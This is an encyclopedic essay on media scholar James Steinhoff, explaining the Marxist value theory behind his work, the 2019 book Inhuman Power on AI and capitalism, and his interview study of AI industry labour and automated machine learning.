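# James Steinhoff: career and writings on artificial intelligence and capitalism

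## Education in Ontario and the Marxist ideas behind his work

James Steinhoff is a media scholar and assistant professor at University College Dublin. He studies the political economy of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning who owns, funds, controls and profits from the technology, and how this shapes it. He is best known for two Marxist books on AI: *Inhuman Power* (2019), written with Nick Dyer-Witheford and Atle Mikkola Kjøsen, and *Automation and Autonomy* (2021), which he wrote alone.

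Steinhoff took a BA in English literature and philosophy at the University of Windsor, in Ontario, between 2005 and 2010, then stayed for a master's degree in philosophy. The CV in his doctoral thesis, *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour* (2019), lists the master's as an MA in 2011, the University of Windsor's page *James Steinhoff* as an MA in 2012, and University College Dublin's profile *James Steinhoff* as an MPhil. From 2014 to 2019 he did a PhD in media studies at the University of Western Ontario. He worked as a teaching assistant throughout, and for the last two years he held a doctoral scholarship of 40,000 Canadian dollars from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, a federal funding agency.

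Steinhoff's early article *Transhumanism and Marxism* (May 2014) compares Marxism with transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to carry humanity past its biological limits. He found that the two agree on a good deal, especially that technical progress must come before any revolution. He suggested to Marxists that automating labour might not be enough to get production out of capitalists' hands, and that it might take something like a molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds goods atom by atom. He warned transhumanists that profit-seeking firms would steer technology away from transhumanist goals. The argument draws on Marx, György Lukács and Herbert Marcuse, and includes no study of a workplace. Unlike his later work, the article is fairly hopeful about what machines might do to capitalism.

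Steinhoff's supervisor at Western was Dyer-Witheford, who had joined the Faculty of Information and Media Studies when it opened in 1997 and helped design its undergraduate programme. By the time he retired in June 2025, he had published eight books and supervised more than 20 graduate students, according to the faculty's own article, FIMS News' *Saying farewell* (2025). He became known for *Cyber-Marx* (1999), a book about class conflict in high-technology capitalism. FIMS News' *Cyber-Marx celebrates 25 years since publication* (2025) lists digital labour and the internet economy among its themes.

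Western's media faculty grew out of a merger between a library and information science school and a journalism school, as Leckie recounts in *Faculty of Information and Media Studies* (2006), so people who studied information systems worked alongside people who studied the press. The faculty also hired specialists in the political economy of media. Scholars in that field had already traced how business and the military built the internet, and AI companies were a natural next subject for them.

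The thesis committee included Christian Fuchs, Anabel Quan-Haase, Alison Hearn and Chris Keep. Fuchs and Dyer-Witheford had argued together for a Marxist approach to internet studies. In his acknowledgements, Steinhoff thanks Kjøsen, who "initiated me into the rites of value form analysis". Most of Steinhoff's later argument relies on this reading of Marx, which is hard to understand without Marx's account of capital.

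### The circuit of capital

Marx saw capital as a process, not a stock of things. He wrote it as M-C-M′, in which someone spends money (M) to produce commodities (C) and sells them for more money (M′).

Suppose a firm starts the day with 200 dollars and spends 100 on materials and 100 on one worker's wage for eight hours. If each hour of work adds 25 dollars of value, the worker adds 200 dollars to the 100 dollars of materials, and the ten finished units are worth 300 dollars, or 30 each. If the firm sells them all at that price, M is 200 and M′ is 300.

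The worker earned back the wage in the first four hours, which Marx calls necessary labour. The other four hours are surplus labour, and the 100 dollars they bring in is surplus value, the value that workers produce beyond their pay and that goes to the owner of the capital. This doesn't require cheating. The firm paid the going price for the worker's capacity to work, roughly what it costs to keep a worker fed and housed, and that capacity yields more in a day than it costs. Marx's technical term for this is "exploitation".

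The 300 dollars can then be reinvested, and no sum counts as enough. In *Marxism and Work in the AI Industry*, an October 2021 interview with DigiLabour, Steinhoff described capital as "a sort of AI", an algorithm with one narrow goal that both workers and capitalists must adapt to. He uses AI as a metaphor here, but he is serious about the determinism it implies.

The firm could get more than 100 dollars in two ways. It could lengthen the day to ten hours at the same wage, which would raise the surplus to 150 dollars. Marx calls this absolute surplus value, and the length of the day limits it. Necessary labour could also shrink. If food and rent became cheaper and the wage fell to 75 dollars, the worker would earn it back in three hours and leave five for the firm. Marx calls this relative surplus value, and it depends on rising productivity across the economy.

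No single firm installs a machine in order to cheapen everybody's groceries, though. It does so because of its rivals. What a unit is worth depends on the time that producers need on average (Marx's "socially necessary labour time"), so a slow firm gets no credit for its extra hours. Suppose one firm buys a machine with which a worker finishes 25 units a day, and that wear on the machine costs 25 dollars a day. For each worker, in the same invented dollars:

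| Situation | Units a day | Price per unit | Costs | Takings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm uses the old method | 10 | 30 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| The first firm with the machine undercuts the rest | 25 | 28 | 375 | 700 | 325 |
| Every firm has the machine | 25 | 19 | 375 | 475 | 100 |
| One firm has kept the old method | 10 | 19 | 200 | 190 | −10 |

The pioneer's advantage lasts only until the others catch up, but the firm that stays out loses money. And if customers still want just 100 units a day, an industry that needed ten workers now needs four.

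It also collects less surplus value, 400 dollars a day, down from 1,000, because in Marx's theory a machine adds only the cost of its own wear to what it produces. In a notebook passage that readers call the "Fragment on Machines", Marx speculated that capital would eventually automate away the labour it depends on and collapse. Marxists disagree about how much to rely on a passage he never published.

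Steinhoff expects job losses to be staggered and indirect rather than a sudden collapse of employment. This is because firms generally buy a machine only when it costs less than the workers it replaces, and layoffs push wages down, which makes workers cheap again.

The claim that only human work creates surplus value depends on the labour theory of value, which most economists abandoned long ago. The pressure on the firm in the last row doesn't depend on that theory, because a company whose costs exceed its rivals' is in trouble under any theory of price. Much of what Steinhoff argues about automation relies only on this pressure.

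### Labour process theory and deskilling

Competition explains why firms want machines. Harry Braverman, who popularised labour process theory in the 1970s, used Frederick Winslow Taylor's "scientific management" to explain how managers transfer tasks from workers to machines. Managers first study workers and collect what they know about the job. They then keep the planning for themselves and leave workers only the execution. Finally, they use their monopoly of knowledge to prescribe each step. The work then takes less skill, a process called deskilling, so the firm can hire people at lower wages. Once a job consists of simple prescribed steps, an engineer can build a machine to do them. Braverman expected deskilling to spread to office work and programming.

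Critics replied that Braverman had ignored workers' resistance, which affects which machines firms choose. His theory was particularly hard to apply to software. Philip Kraft argued in 1977 that programmers were being deskilled like everyone else, but Rowena Barrett later described "responsible autonomy", in which managers give developers freedom because it benefits the firm. Andrews, Lair and Landry, who studied software start-ups in 2005, called the work a craft because managers could not standardise it without knowing in advance which problems would arise and how to solve them.

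Steinhoff adopted the method but was sceptical of the conclusion about craft. He found almost no labour process research on the making of AI, and he wrote his thesis to fill that gap.

### Post-operaismo and immaterial labour

The theory he set out to test comes from Italy, where operaismo ("workerism") took shape among theorists and workers in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1964 Mario Tronti, one of its founders, reversed the usual Marxist order of events by arguing that workers' struggles come first and employers reorganise production in response. Theorists of its successor, post-operaismo, add that computers and networks have shifted power further towards workers. The best-known statement of post-operaismo is *Empire*, by Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri.

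Its central concept is immaterial labour, which Maurizio Lazzarato defined as labour that "produces the informational and cultural content of the commodity". Hardt and Negri count three kinds: industrial work transformed by communication technology, work with symbols and information, and work on people's feelings, such as care and entertainment. According to the argument, people who do such work cooperate through language and networks and do not need an employer to organise them, so capital can only capture what they have already made together. The argument also holds that Marx's account of value no longer applies, because nobody can measure an idea or a relationship in hours. Hardt and Negri saw in this the potential for "a kind of spontaneous and elementary communism".

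This view is more plausible than its vocabulary makes it sound. The researchers who called programming a craft were not committed to Italian theory, but they also concluded that managers could not take over software workers' knowledge.

Its weak point is its scope. The term "immaterial labour" sometimes means skilled work with computers and sometimes the activity of practically everyone, an ambiguity Steinhoff takes up from an earlier critic, David Camfield. He settles on the first meaning, reasoning that high-tech work remains the theory's main point of reference, and picks AI workers as the clearest example. That is a fair choice, since they should have the new autonomy if anyone does, but it means his evidence bears much less on nurses or entertainers.

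English-speaking readers usually call operaismo and its descendants "autonomist Marxism", which is one of the main subjects of *Cyber-Marx*. Steinhoff was therefore criticising a branch of the tradition that his supervisor, Dyer-Witheford, had helped to bring into media studies. Dyer-Witheford evidently did not object, since *Inhuman Power*, on which he is the first author, also argues against post-operaismo. Steinhoff does not reject the older Italian school. In the DigiLabour interview he welcomed recent attempts to revive operaismo for the study of platform work, and worried only that they might neglect what capital can do with technology.

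### The New Reading of Marx

His reply to post-operaismo on value comes from the New Reading of Marx, which began at about the same time as operaismo among German-speaking scholars, many of them students of the philosopher Theodor Adorno. These writers hold that value is a social relation, not a substance that workers put into goods, and that it depends on exchange as well as production. If the ten units in the illustration go unsold, the worker has still done eight hours of work, but the firm does not have the 200 dollars of new value. Michael Heinrich, one of the school's main exponents, says that before the sale one can only estimate the amount of value.

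"Value form" means the social form that products take when people make them for sale. When markets price the results of very different jobs, such as welding and writing code, they treat those jobs as equal. Marx called labour seen this way, as interchangeable with any other, abstract labour. Under the New Reading, it is therefore no crisis if nobody can say how many hours of whose thinking went into a program, because buyers never counted those hours.

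Steinhoff likes the approach because it attaches "no necessary revolutionary significance" to high-tech work and shows what such work has in common with other jobs. He also thinks it provides an explanation that other critics of AI lack. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, for example, connects the technology to environmental destruction, exploitation and racial discrimination but, he complains, cannot explain why AI is involved in all of them. He attributes this to the competitive pursuit of value.

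Such a general explanation reveals little about what happens in any particular office. Even sympathetic writers such as Werner Bonefeld and Frederick Harry Pitts concede that the New Reading has often neglected class conflict, and its theorists have written little about specific technologies. Labour process researchers, by contrast, tend to know the workplace in detail but leave the circuit of capital in the background. This is presumably why Steinhoff uses both approaches. He tells readers that every account of Marx is an interpretation and that his own summary leans towards the New Reading. He also suggests that automation by AI could, in the long run, undermine the New Reading's assumption that value and human labour depend on each other.

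## Inhuman Power, the 2019 book with Dyer-Witheford and Kjøsen

Pluto Press published *Inhuman Power* on 20 June 2019, while Steinhoff was still a doctoral candidate. His co-authors worked in the same faculty. Dyer-Witheford was supervising his thesis, and Kjøsen was an assistant professor who wrote on Marxist political economy, logistics and retailing. In their acknowledgements, the three trace the book to a panel they gave in April 2017 at a Hofstra University conference marking 150 years of Marx's *Capital*.

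The book's chapters are unsigned, so only the three writers' other work gives any clue to who wrote what. In 2018 Kjøsen had published an article whose German title means "Do androids dream of surplus value?", which is close to the subject of the third chapter. Steinhoff was writing his thesis on the AI industry, which takes up much of the first chapter. In an August 2019 interview with DigiLabour, Dyer-Witheford, the senior author, called the book "a synthetic collaboration" and warned that the other two might stress different things. The argument is best attributed to all three.

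The title comes from Marx, who wrote in 1844 that "an inhuman power rules over everything". He meant that workers had lost control of what they made and how they made it. Steinhoff and his co-authors see AI as the culmination of that process, the point at which the market system becomes autonomous. They call the present stage "actually-existing AI-capitalism", after the old phrase for the Soviet bloc, and allow that it may stall and collapse as the bloc did.

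### Two positions on the left

*Inhuman Power* argues against two opinions about AI that were common among left-wing writers. The first was that automation is mostly hype. Astra Taylor, for example, argued in "The Automation Charade" (2018) that supposedly automatic systems conceal a great deal of human work. Steinhoff and his co-authors agree that employers use talk of robots to intimidate workers, but they think this view underrates the technology. Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that the view contained "a large part of truth" for the moment but might well fail in the long run.

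The second was left accelerationism, the view that socialists should speed up automation and use it for their own ends. Its best-known statements are *Inventing the Future* by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, Paul Mason's *Postcapitalism* and Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*. These writers argue that if machines can do most of the work, people no longer need to sell their time to live, and a universal basic income could replace the wage. They can quote Marx, who often praised the productive powers that capitalism develops. Unlike many of their critics, they also have a practical plan for existing technology.

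The book's other main target is post-operaismo, with its confidence in networked workers. Dyer-Witheford admitted to DigiLabour that he had helped spread this optimism. He changed his mind because Google, Amazon and Facebook had since taken control of the networks and the data people produce on them.

### AI as a general condition of production

The first chapter starts from a 2016 remark by Andrew Ng, a former head of Google's AI research group Google Brain, who called AI "the new electricity". Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff restate the comparison in Marx's terms. Marx used "general conditions of production" for the technologies, institutions and practices that form the environment for production in a given place and time. A road or a telegraph line, for example, serves every firm in the district, whereas a loom serves the firm that owns it. If AI became infrastructure of this kind,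 every business would take machine perception and reasoning for granted, as it now does electric light. The book's term for such infrastructure is the "means of cognition".

Dyer-Witheford pointed out to DigiLabour that a general condition of production is not necessarily free, since the railway tycoons made their millions by building one. The same would presumably hold for AI. Once every firm has it, none gains an edge from it, but whoever rents it out still collects rent.

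The authors thought this outcome plausible because governments were subsidising AI heavily for economic and military reasons, and companies were giving many of their tools away. *Inhuman Power* argues that open-source software serves the profit motive by bringing a company free programming, potential recruits and users for its platform. Those users then depend on cloud computing, which a few companies own.

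*Inhuman Power* lists six leading American companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. IBM was already falling behind because it had no large stock of customer data and had to buy medical firms to get some. *Cybernetic Circulation Complex* (Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni, 2026) drops IBM from the list and adds the chipmaker Nvidia and the carmaker Tesla.

The chapter has better evidence of what companies wanted than of what they had achieved. *Inhuman Power* cites a 2017 survey in which AI adoption was still low outside the largest technology firms. It also reports estimates of the industry's size that can hardly describe the same thing, with revenue of 126 billion dollars in 2015 but worldwide spending on AI of 19.1 billion in 2018. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff are open about this and say that any transformation was in its earliest phase. They claim that AI *could*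 become a general condition of production.

Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff dispute the post-operaist reading of Marx's "general intellect", the knowledge of a whole society applied to production. Post-operaist writers locate it in networked people, while the three authors return to Marx's own version, in which it is embodied in machines that capital owns. They concede that AI still learned largely from data that people produced, but hold that its developers aim at "unprecedented independence from labour".

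Steinhoff (2019) wrote alone about the same slogan in *Cognition On Tap*, which describes how companies present AI as a utility that customers draw on like water or power. He thinks critics are right to answer the hype by pointing out that machine learning is only statistical prediction, but he argues that this leaves out who pays for the research and why. Beyond the usual worries about biased algorithms and lost jobs, he considers a consequence that several companies themselves predicted, "the curation of human subjectivities", or roughly the management of what people think and want.

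### Work, consumption and surplus population

The book's second chapter is also concerned with life outside work. Autonomist Marxists had coined the term "social factory" for the idea that capital organises homes, schools and shops as well as workplaces, and they hoped that people could resist it in all these places. Steinhoff and his co-authors keep the term but doubt that this hope is justified. In their account, the decades after the 1970s saw automation, the movement of factories to cheaper countries, a boom in finance and a decline in workers' power.

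AI companies spent heavily on experts but sent the cleaning of training data to low-wage countries. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind spent an average of 345,000 dollars on each employee in 2016. *Inhuman Power* suggests that both the experts and the data cleaners may be building the software that will replace them. In other industries, AI often put more pressure on workers without replacing them. Non.copyriot's *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a long commentary on the book, gives the example of Amazon, where robots cut order-processing time by a fifth while warehouse staff worked harder. It also mentions a 2017 forecast that driverless vehicles could replace 4.4 million of the 6.4 million truck drivers in Europe and the United States.

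To analyze consumption, the authors use the philosopher Bernard Stiegler's idea of "grammatization", the breaking up of a continuous activity into separate units. The alphabet did this to speech, and social media companies do it to daily life when they record where people go, what they watch and who their friends are. A company can use these records to predict what people will do and then prompt them to do it, for instance with a recommendation, which helps make the prediction come true.

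"Surplus population" is Marx's name for people whom capital does not need as workers. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff expect AI to increase this population, though they think the change may come as a "slow tsunami" spread over ordinary booms and recessions. They disagree with the computer scientists who predicted sudden mass unemployment and with the economists who expected new jobs to make up for the lost ones. Their forecast is hard to check, because such a gradual change would be hard to distinguish from those ordinary booms and recessions for years at a time.

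The chapter includes a "heptagon of struggles", seven conflicts already under way:

- workers against management by algorithm, in warehouses, delivery and online piecework
- technology employees against their employers' military and border contracts
- campaigns against surveillance
- campaigns against racial and sexual discrimination by algorithms
- city residents against corporate control of urban data
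- users leaving social networks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over political manipulation
- the wider public backlash against large technology firms

Dyer-Witheford conceded to DigiLabour that none of these movements necessarily had AI as its central demand. He called AI an "invisible attractor" around which they were forming, though many of the people involved might not share that interpretation.

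### Whether a machine could create value

The third chapter, the most original part of the book, deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can apply what it learns from one kind of task to another and handle unfamiliar ones. AGI was a small part of the industry in 2019, with 45 projects worldwide by the book's count. The chapter examines whether such a system would create surplus value, which Marx held only human labour could do.

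Marx treated labour as exclusively human. He counted a horse pulling a plough as equipment, because he thought only people imagine a result beforehand, plan how to reach it and change their methods. *Inhuman Power* argues that research on animals has blurred this line, and that machines are blurring it too. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it made moves that people would have called creative and intuitive in a human player.

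In their view, AlphaGo still did not labour, because it could only play Go. Generality distinguishes human labour, since the same person can learn to weld, cook or keep accounts. A narrow system lacks this generality however well it performs, but an AGI would have it by definition, so an AGI could labour in Marx's sense.

Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff argue that an AGI would not necessarily create value, because value is a social relation, an idea familiar from the New Reading of Marx. Marx's wage worker is "doubly free", meaning free to sell the capacity to work and "free" of any other means of living. An AGI that a firm has bought is free in neither sense. It is fixed capital like any other machine, so it creates no new value. To create value, it would have to become a legal person with needs it could meet only by working for pay.

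Suppose such an AGI replaces the worker who earned 100 dollars a day and added 200 dollars of value. It must buy 100 dollars' worth of electricity and computing power every day, and can get the money only by hiring itself out. The firm pays it 100 dollars, receives 200 dollars of new value and keeps the difference. The circuit of capital is unchanged except that no human takes part in production.

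This matters to Marxists because if machines could become workers, capital could survive the full automation that was supposed to destroy it in the "Fragment on Machines", and would no longer need people. Humanity might then end up, as *Inhuman Power* puts it, "as outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital".

The weak point in the argument is the step from owned machine to wage-earner, because a company that already owns an AGI has no obvious reason to free it and pay it. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff describe what would have to be true for an AGI to create value, but are less convincing on why anyone would bring it about. Their fear for human workers doesn't depend on this step. A machine that does every job for less than a person costs would make people redundant whether or not it creates value in Marx's sense.

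Other Marxists would not go even this far. Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, defends the older position that human labour alone is the ultimate cause of profit. But this position is hard to maintain. According to Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Wright also accepts that humans can be thought of as very sophisticated machines, and that one could measure an economy's costs in oil, corn or energy as well as in labour time.

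### Obsolescence and communist revolution

According to the publisher's description, the book concludes that AI, on its present path, will make humanity obsolete or turn people into transhumans "working for a wage until the heat death of the universe", and that only communist revolution can prevent this.

Like Ray Kurzweil, who predicts a "singularity" around 2045, when machines overtake human intelligence, *Inhuman Power* discusses a system that repeatedly redesigns itself and leaves people behind. But the book locates the danger more in the companies that would build such a system, and the competition that drives them, than in a machine that escapes its makers' control. Dyer-Witheford spoke to DigiLabour of a "capitalist directed 'singularity'" that would produce a successor species in the name of efficiency. On this account, the market is already beyond human control. Nick Land, a right-wing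 accelerationist whom the book discusses, also treats AI and capitalism as a single process, but he celebrates it.

Steinhoff and his co-authors therefore reply to the left accelerationists that automation with a basic income would leave people without any power over production, still buying everything they need from the companies that own the machines. They also doubt that a socialist government could simply take over the machines, drawing on an argument about logistics between two other Marxists. Alberto Toscano complained that radicals who want only to sabotage supply chains have no plan for using them afterwards. Jasper Bernes replied that nobody can sort technologies into good ones, like antibiotics, and bad ones, like nuclear weapons, because each belongs to a larger system built for profit.

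The "communist AI" of the book's conclusion lies between these positions. It would mean expropriating the AI companies, owning the technology collectively, giving workers a say in how it develops and cutting working hours. The authors give few details, and they disagreed about where it should lead. Dyer-Witheford leaned towards degrowth, a planned reduction of economic activity in rich societies, and said that some of his co-authors were more interested in a communist transhumanism. Steinhoff was very likely one of them, given his 2014 article on the subject. He was still discussing the socialist roots of transhumanism, along with criticisms of degrowth, on the *Bread and Robots* podcast some years later.

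The claim that *only* revolution would help is the hardest to accept. Competition prevents any company from stopping automation by itself, but a law that bound every company might still slow them all, and several of the seven struggles are for such laws.

### Reviews

Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, found the idea of AI as infrastructure "cogent", particularly for explaining why companies such as Microsoft invest in open-source software. He thought the book's creative use of Marx was its most innovative feature, and he expected it to find readers outside universities. His main complaint was that the authors treat ecology only cursorily. He also wanted them to do more with science fiction, which they use for a few illustrations.

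Ozancan Bozkurt, a graduate student in Istanbul who reviewed the book in 2023, disagreed about the science fiction, which he counted among the book's strengths, but made the same complaint about climate. The complaint is fair. The authors note that data centres use a lot of energy, but their argument about obsolescence does not depend on it. Dyer-Witheford did not discuss the subject at length until his 2026 book with Alessandra Mularoni, which covers the technology sector's part in the ecological crisis. Neither Khreiche nor Bozkurt challenged the reasoning about AGI and value, where the book is most open to dispute.

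A Spanish translation of the book, *Poder inhumano*, appeared in Buenos Aires in 2024, five years after the original. Petkovska (2024) also published a two-page review of the English edition, *Book review*.

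## The study of work in the AI industry, 2019 to 2021

*Inhuman Power* suggested that AI experts might be building the software that would replace them. By then, Steinhoff had asked some of those experts about this for his doctoral thesis, which he completed in November 2019. He turned the thesis into *Automation and Autonomy*, published by Palgrave Macmillan in 2021. According to University College Dublin, he held two postdoctoral posts before he moved to Dublin, one at the University of Toronto Mississauga and one at the eScience Institute, a data science centre at the University of Washington. He was at Toronto Mississauga when DigiLabour interviewed him about the book in October 2021.

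In the thesis and the book, he asked whether work in the AI industry shows the independence from capital that post-operaismo attributes to immaterial labour. To answer this, he traced the industry's history, studied who owns it, and interviewed people who work in it.

### The interviews

Steinhoff emailed AI companies, first in Canada and then, when few replied, around the world. He reports in the thesis that he sent 92 emails, got fewer than 20 responses and found some interviewees by word of mouth. Between July 2017 and January 2018 he interviewed 16 people for about an hour each, nearly all by phone or video call. He discarded one interview, with a manager at a utility company that used AI but didn't sell it. That left 15, the number he had planned for in his consent letter.

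Five of the 15 were chief executives. The rest were four scientists, three engineers, a programmer, an intern and a doctoral student at a research institute with close ties to industry. Most worked at start-ups, and nine had been in their jobs for about a year or less. All were men, although Steinhoff had written to several prominent women in the field.

He asked them to describe a typical day, their hours, their tools and how their workplace was organised, and whether they expected machines to take over any of their own work. He began with about 30 questions and soon cut them to 16. He dropped a question about income because the first three people he asked refused to answer it.

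Steinhoff took his figures on pay from other sources. Data engineers averaged about 130,000 US dollars a year and data analysts about half that, while the online pieceworkers who label images and clean up data often made less than five dollars an hour. He interviewed none of these "ghost workers", as the researchers Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri call them, because he did not yet know how much the industry depended on them.

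### Building a machine learning system

Nearly everything these companies sold was machine learning, software that learns from examples. Steinhoff divides the work of making it into three stages. The first is data processing. To build a system that recognises stop signs, for instance, people collect photographs, throw out the unusable ones and label the rest. They may also choose which features of the data the software should use. In the second stage, model building, an algorithm adjusts a model until its output matches the labels well enough, and the builders hope it will also recognise signs in new photographs. In the third, deployment, engineers fit the model into a customer's existing software, often by translating between programming languages, and retrain it as conditions change.

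Data scientists spend little of their time building models, although that is the prestigious part of the job. In a 2016 survey that Steinhoff cites, they spent 60% of their working hours cleaning and organising data, 19% collecting it, and 7% building training sets and refining algorithms.

The hours were long. One engineer, who considered 50 to 60 hours a week low, recalled his chief executive calling a 40-hour week mediocre. A data scientist spent 40% of his time on clients' requests. Methods also went out of date quickly, so several interviewees constantly retrained themselves with research papers and online courses. Steinhoff attributes all this to competition, and one of the chief executives more or less agreed, saying that his company aimed to make as much money as possible as quickly as possible.

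### Freedom under supervision

Nearly all the interviewees worked under some version of Agile, a way of organising software projects into "sprints" of a week to a month. The team has to deliver working software at the end of each sprint. In Scrum, a popular form of Agile, the team decides for itself how to do the work and meets for about 15 minutes a day to report progress.

The workers generally liked this. A lead scientist said that other people chose his projects but that he had "absolute freedom to choose between techniques". This is close to the "responsible autonomy" that Barrett had described among software developers.

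Steinhoff agrees that the freedom is real, but he thinks it makes close supervision possible. At one company, managers treated an engineer's deadline as a promise. If he missed it, he had to send daily or even hourly updates, and a colleague who had co-signed the promise was also responsible. Several firms used JIRA, a program that logs each task and its progress for managers. It can also track hours and take screenshots of a worker's computer as often as every minute. None of the workers Steinhoff quotes mentions screenshots, though, so he has better evidence of pressure than of surveillance.

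Steinhoff also cites a 2002 guide to Scrum in which Ken Schwaber and Mike Beedle compare software projects to chemical plants whose processes nobody fully understands, so operators have to keep inspecting them. They add that the plants become more automated as understanding improves. Steinhoff concludes that managers watch expert workers because they cannot yet tell them what to do, and will keep watching until they can automate the work. Schwaber and Beedle did not say this about programmers, and the interviews don't show that any manager planned it.

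### Synthetic automation

Steinhoff hadn't expected the interviewees to tell him that their own work was already being automated. One programmer thought that 70 to 80% of programming was drudgery that machines would soon do, and he was applying for a doctorate in mathematics to get away from it. Others wanted more automation because it would free them from routine. One chief executive thought the idea was hopeless. He said that programs that write code had a poor record and that no real company used them in production.

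Steinhoff's interviewees could tell him little about how this automation worked, so he worked it out from technical papers, trade journalism and company announcements. The main technique was automated machine learning (AutoML), which uses software to search for a good model design.

Taylorist managers had to write down how workers did a job before anyone could build a machine to do it. Machine learning work was hard to describe this way because the experts couldn't explain their own choices. A senior engineer told Steinhoff that designing a neural network involved "a lot of dark art" and that nobody had a firm theory of what made one design better than another.

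An invented example shows how AutoML gets around this. Suppose a factory wants software that spots cracked parts in photographs. The designer must choose the number of layers in the model (five options), their width (four), how fast the model learns (five) and how large a patch of the picture it examines at once (three), which makes 300 possible designs. An engineer who trains and studies three a day will test 30 in two working weeks, and will use experience to guess which 30 are worth testing. A Taylorist manager would have to find out how the engineer makes those guesses.

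AutoML software can try all 300 designs. If each takes an hour to train and the factory rents 50 machines, the search takes six hours. The software then tests every design on photographs it kept out of training and chooses the one that makes the fewest mistakes, without anyone having to record the engineer's know-how.

Real searches follow the same principle, but they usually involve too many designs to try them all. Steinhoff cites an estimate that a ten-layer network has about ten billion possible designs, so the software has to use its early results to decide what to try next.

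Steinhoff called this "automation without codification" in the thesis. By 2021 he was calling it "synthetic automation", and he gave it its own section in the book, whose concluding chapter is titled "Harry Braverman Overdrive". He told DigiLabour that he took the word "synthetic" from the Marxist philosopher Alfred Sohn-Rethel, who wrote about "synthetic timing", in which managers calculate how long a job should take from abstract specifications without observing anyone do it.

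Steinhoff's best evidence that AutoML worked is a competition in April 2019, in which Google entered an AutoML system against leading data scientists. The task was to predict defects in car parts from data about their materials and test results. The system came second, with no human help once it had the data. However, the organisers had already chosen the problem, collected the data and decided how to score the answers, and such work takes up most of a data scientist's time.

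The factory example has the same gap, because people must still decide whether missing a crack is worse than raising a false alarm and draw up the list of options. "Without codification" is therefore too strong, since people using AutoML still have to write down what counts as success, even if they no longer have to write down how the expert works.

Steinhoff answers the researchers who called programming a craft because managers couldn't know the solutions in advance. AutoML can find a solution nobody knew beforehand, at least where a computer can score the result.

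### Autonomy or obsolescence

Steinhoff presents the post-operaist case in the strongest form he can. He describes it as a loop in which workers master computers and make them part of how they think and act, which lets them cooperate through networks without an employer. In this account, they then use that independence to take over more technology, and the loop repeats until they no longer need capital.

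Steinhoff rejects each step of the post-operaist argument that labour is becoming independent of capital. AI workers rely on computing power that a handful of companies own, and even OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, turned to Microsoft for money and cloud computing. Open-source software offers little independence either, since paid developers made well over 85% of the contributions to the 2017 version of Linux. Managers still organise cooperation through methods such as Scrum, and the experts themselves are becoming easier to replace. He concludes that post-operaismo "mistakes obsolescence for autonomy", because the growing independence its theorists noticed belongs to capital.

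This argument underlies his comparison of capital to an AI with one narrow goal. He told DigiLabour that AutoML might be a new case of what Marx called the production of "machines by means of machines", which had allowed large-scale industry to take over in the nineteenth century. In the thesis he imagines generations of AI, each building the next, until the original human work hardly matters.

The comparison is of little use for prediction, because somebody specifies an algorithm's objective, whereas capital's "goal" comes out of many firms' decisions, which workers can sometimes change. Google's employees made the company drop work on drone vision for the Pentagon in 2018. Steinhoff calls such victories "local, temporary or marginal", but allows that they could be signs of the autonomy he denies. He adds that if AI becomes basic infrastructure, the people who run it could disrupt the economy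 much as dockworkers can.

Post-operaists could reply that Hardt and Negri describe a tendency and accept that workers can gain autonomy while an employer still commands them. Fifteen interviews cannot refute a claim about a tendency, but it is hard to think of evidence that could, which is a problem for the theory.

A better reply is that AutoML still depends on labour. In *Vectors for Workers*, a lecture that draws heavily on operaismo, Pasquinelli (2025) discusses Romano Alquati's research at the Olivetti computer factory in the early 1960s. Alquati argued that workers constantly make small judgements and measurements, and that this information gives the product its value. According to Pasquinelli, the knowledge that firms stored in databases and techniques later laid the groundwork for AI. In the factory example, the software can recognise a crack without the engineer's knowledge, but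 only because inspectors have marked cracks in thousands of photographs.

Steinhoff is probably too quick to treat automation without codification as automation without workers' knowledge, though he expected companies to rely less on that knowledge by generating synthetic data. But this objection isn't enough to defend the claim about autonomy, because inspectors whose judgements train a machine may lose their jobs even though their contribution was essential.

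Steinhoff acknowledges that his sample was small and included no women or ghost workers, and that he did not observe anyone at work or interview the customers who buy AI. He also says that his technical knowledge was limited and that his argument may not apply to other immaterial labour, such as making YouTube videos independently.

He also doesn't mention the mismatch between his interviewees, most of whom worked at start-ups, and the large companies, including Google and Facebook, that were leading the development of AutoML. Some of his evidence about AutoML comes from advertising, such as the claim that one product gives a nearly hundredfold saving in time. His account of hours and management is therefore better supported than his more original account of automation.

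The book received at least one independent review, by Anthony Duben in *Computing Reviews* in August 2022. In the extract on the publisher's page, Duben praises the clarity of the argument and warns readers that the book is "basically a philosophical treatise", but says it is worth the effort. His description is fair, given how much of the argument is about Marx. The same page also carries endorsements, rather than reviews, from Frederick Harry Pitts and the philosopher Tony Smith. Steinhoff relies on Pitts's criticisms of post-operaismo throughout the thesis, so Pitts is hardly a neutral judge.

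### The forecast in 2026

Steinhoff was right that machines would take over this kind of work. One chief executive he interviewed guessed that within 20 years people would describe an app aloud and a computer would build it. Less than ten years later, AI was writing most of the code at a leading AI company.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing that Claude writes 90% of its code, as LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported. An amended filing put the share for September at over 90% and showed that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief.

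The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2024, but the median answer in a company poll of 130 research staff was that they were getting about four times as much done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports both figures.

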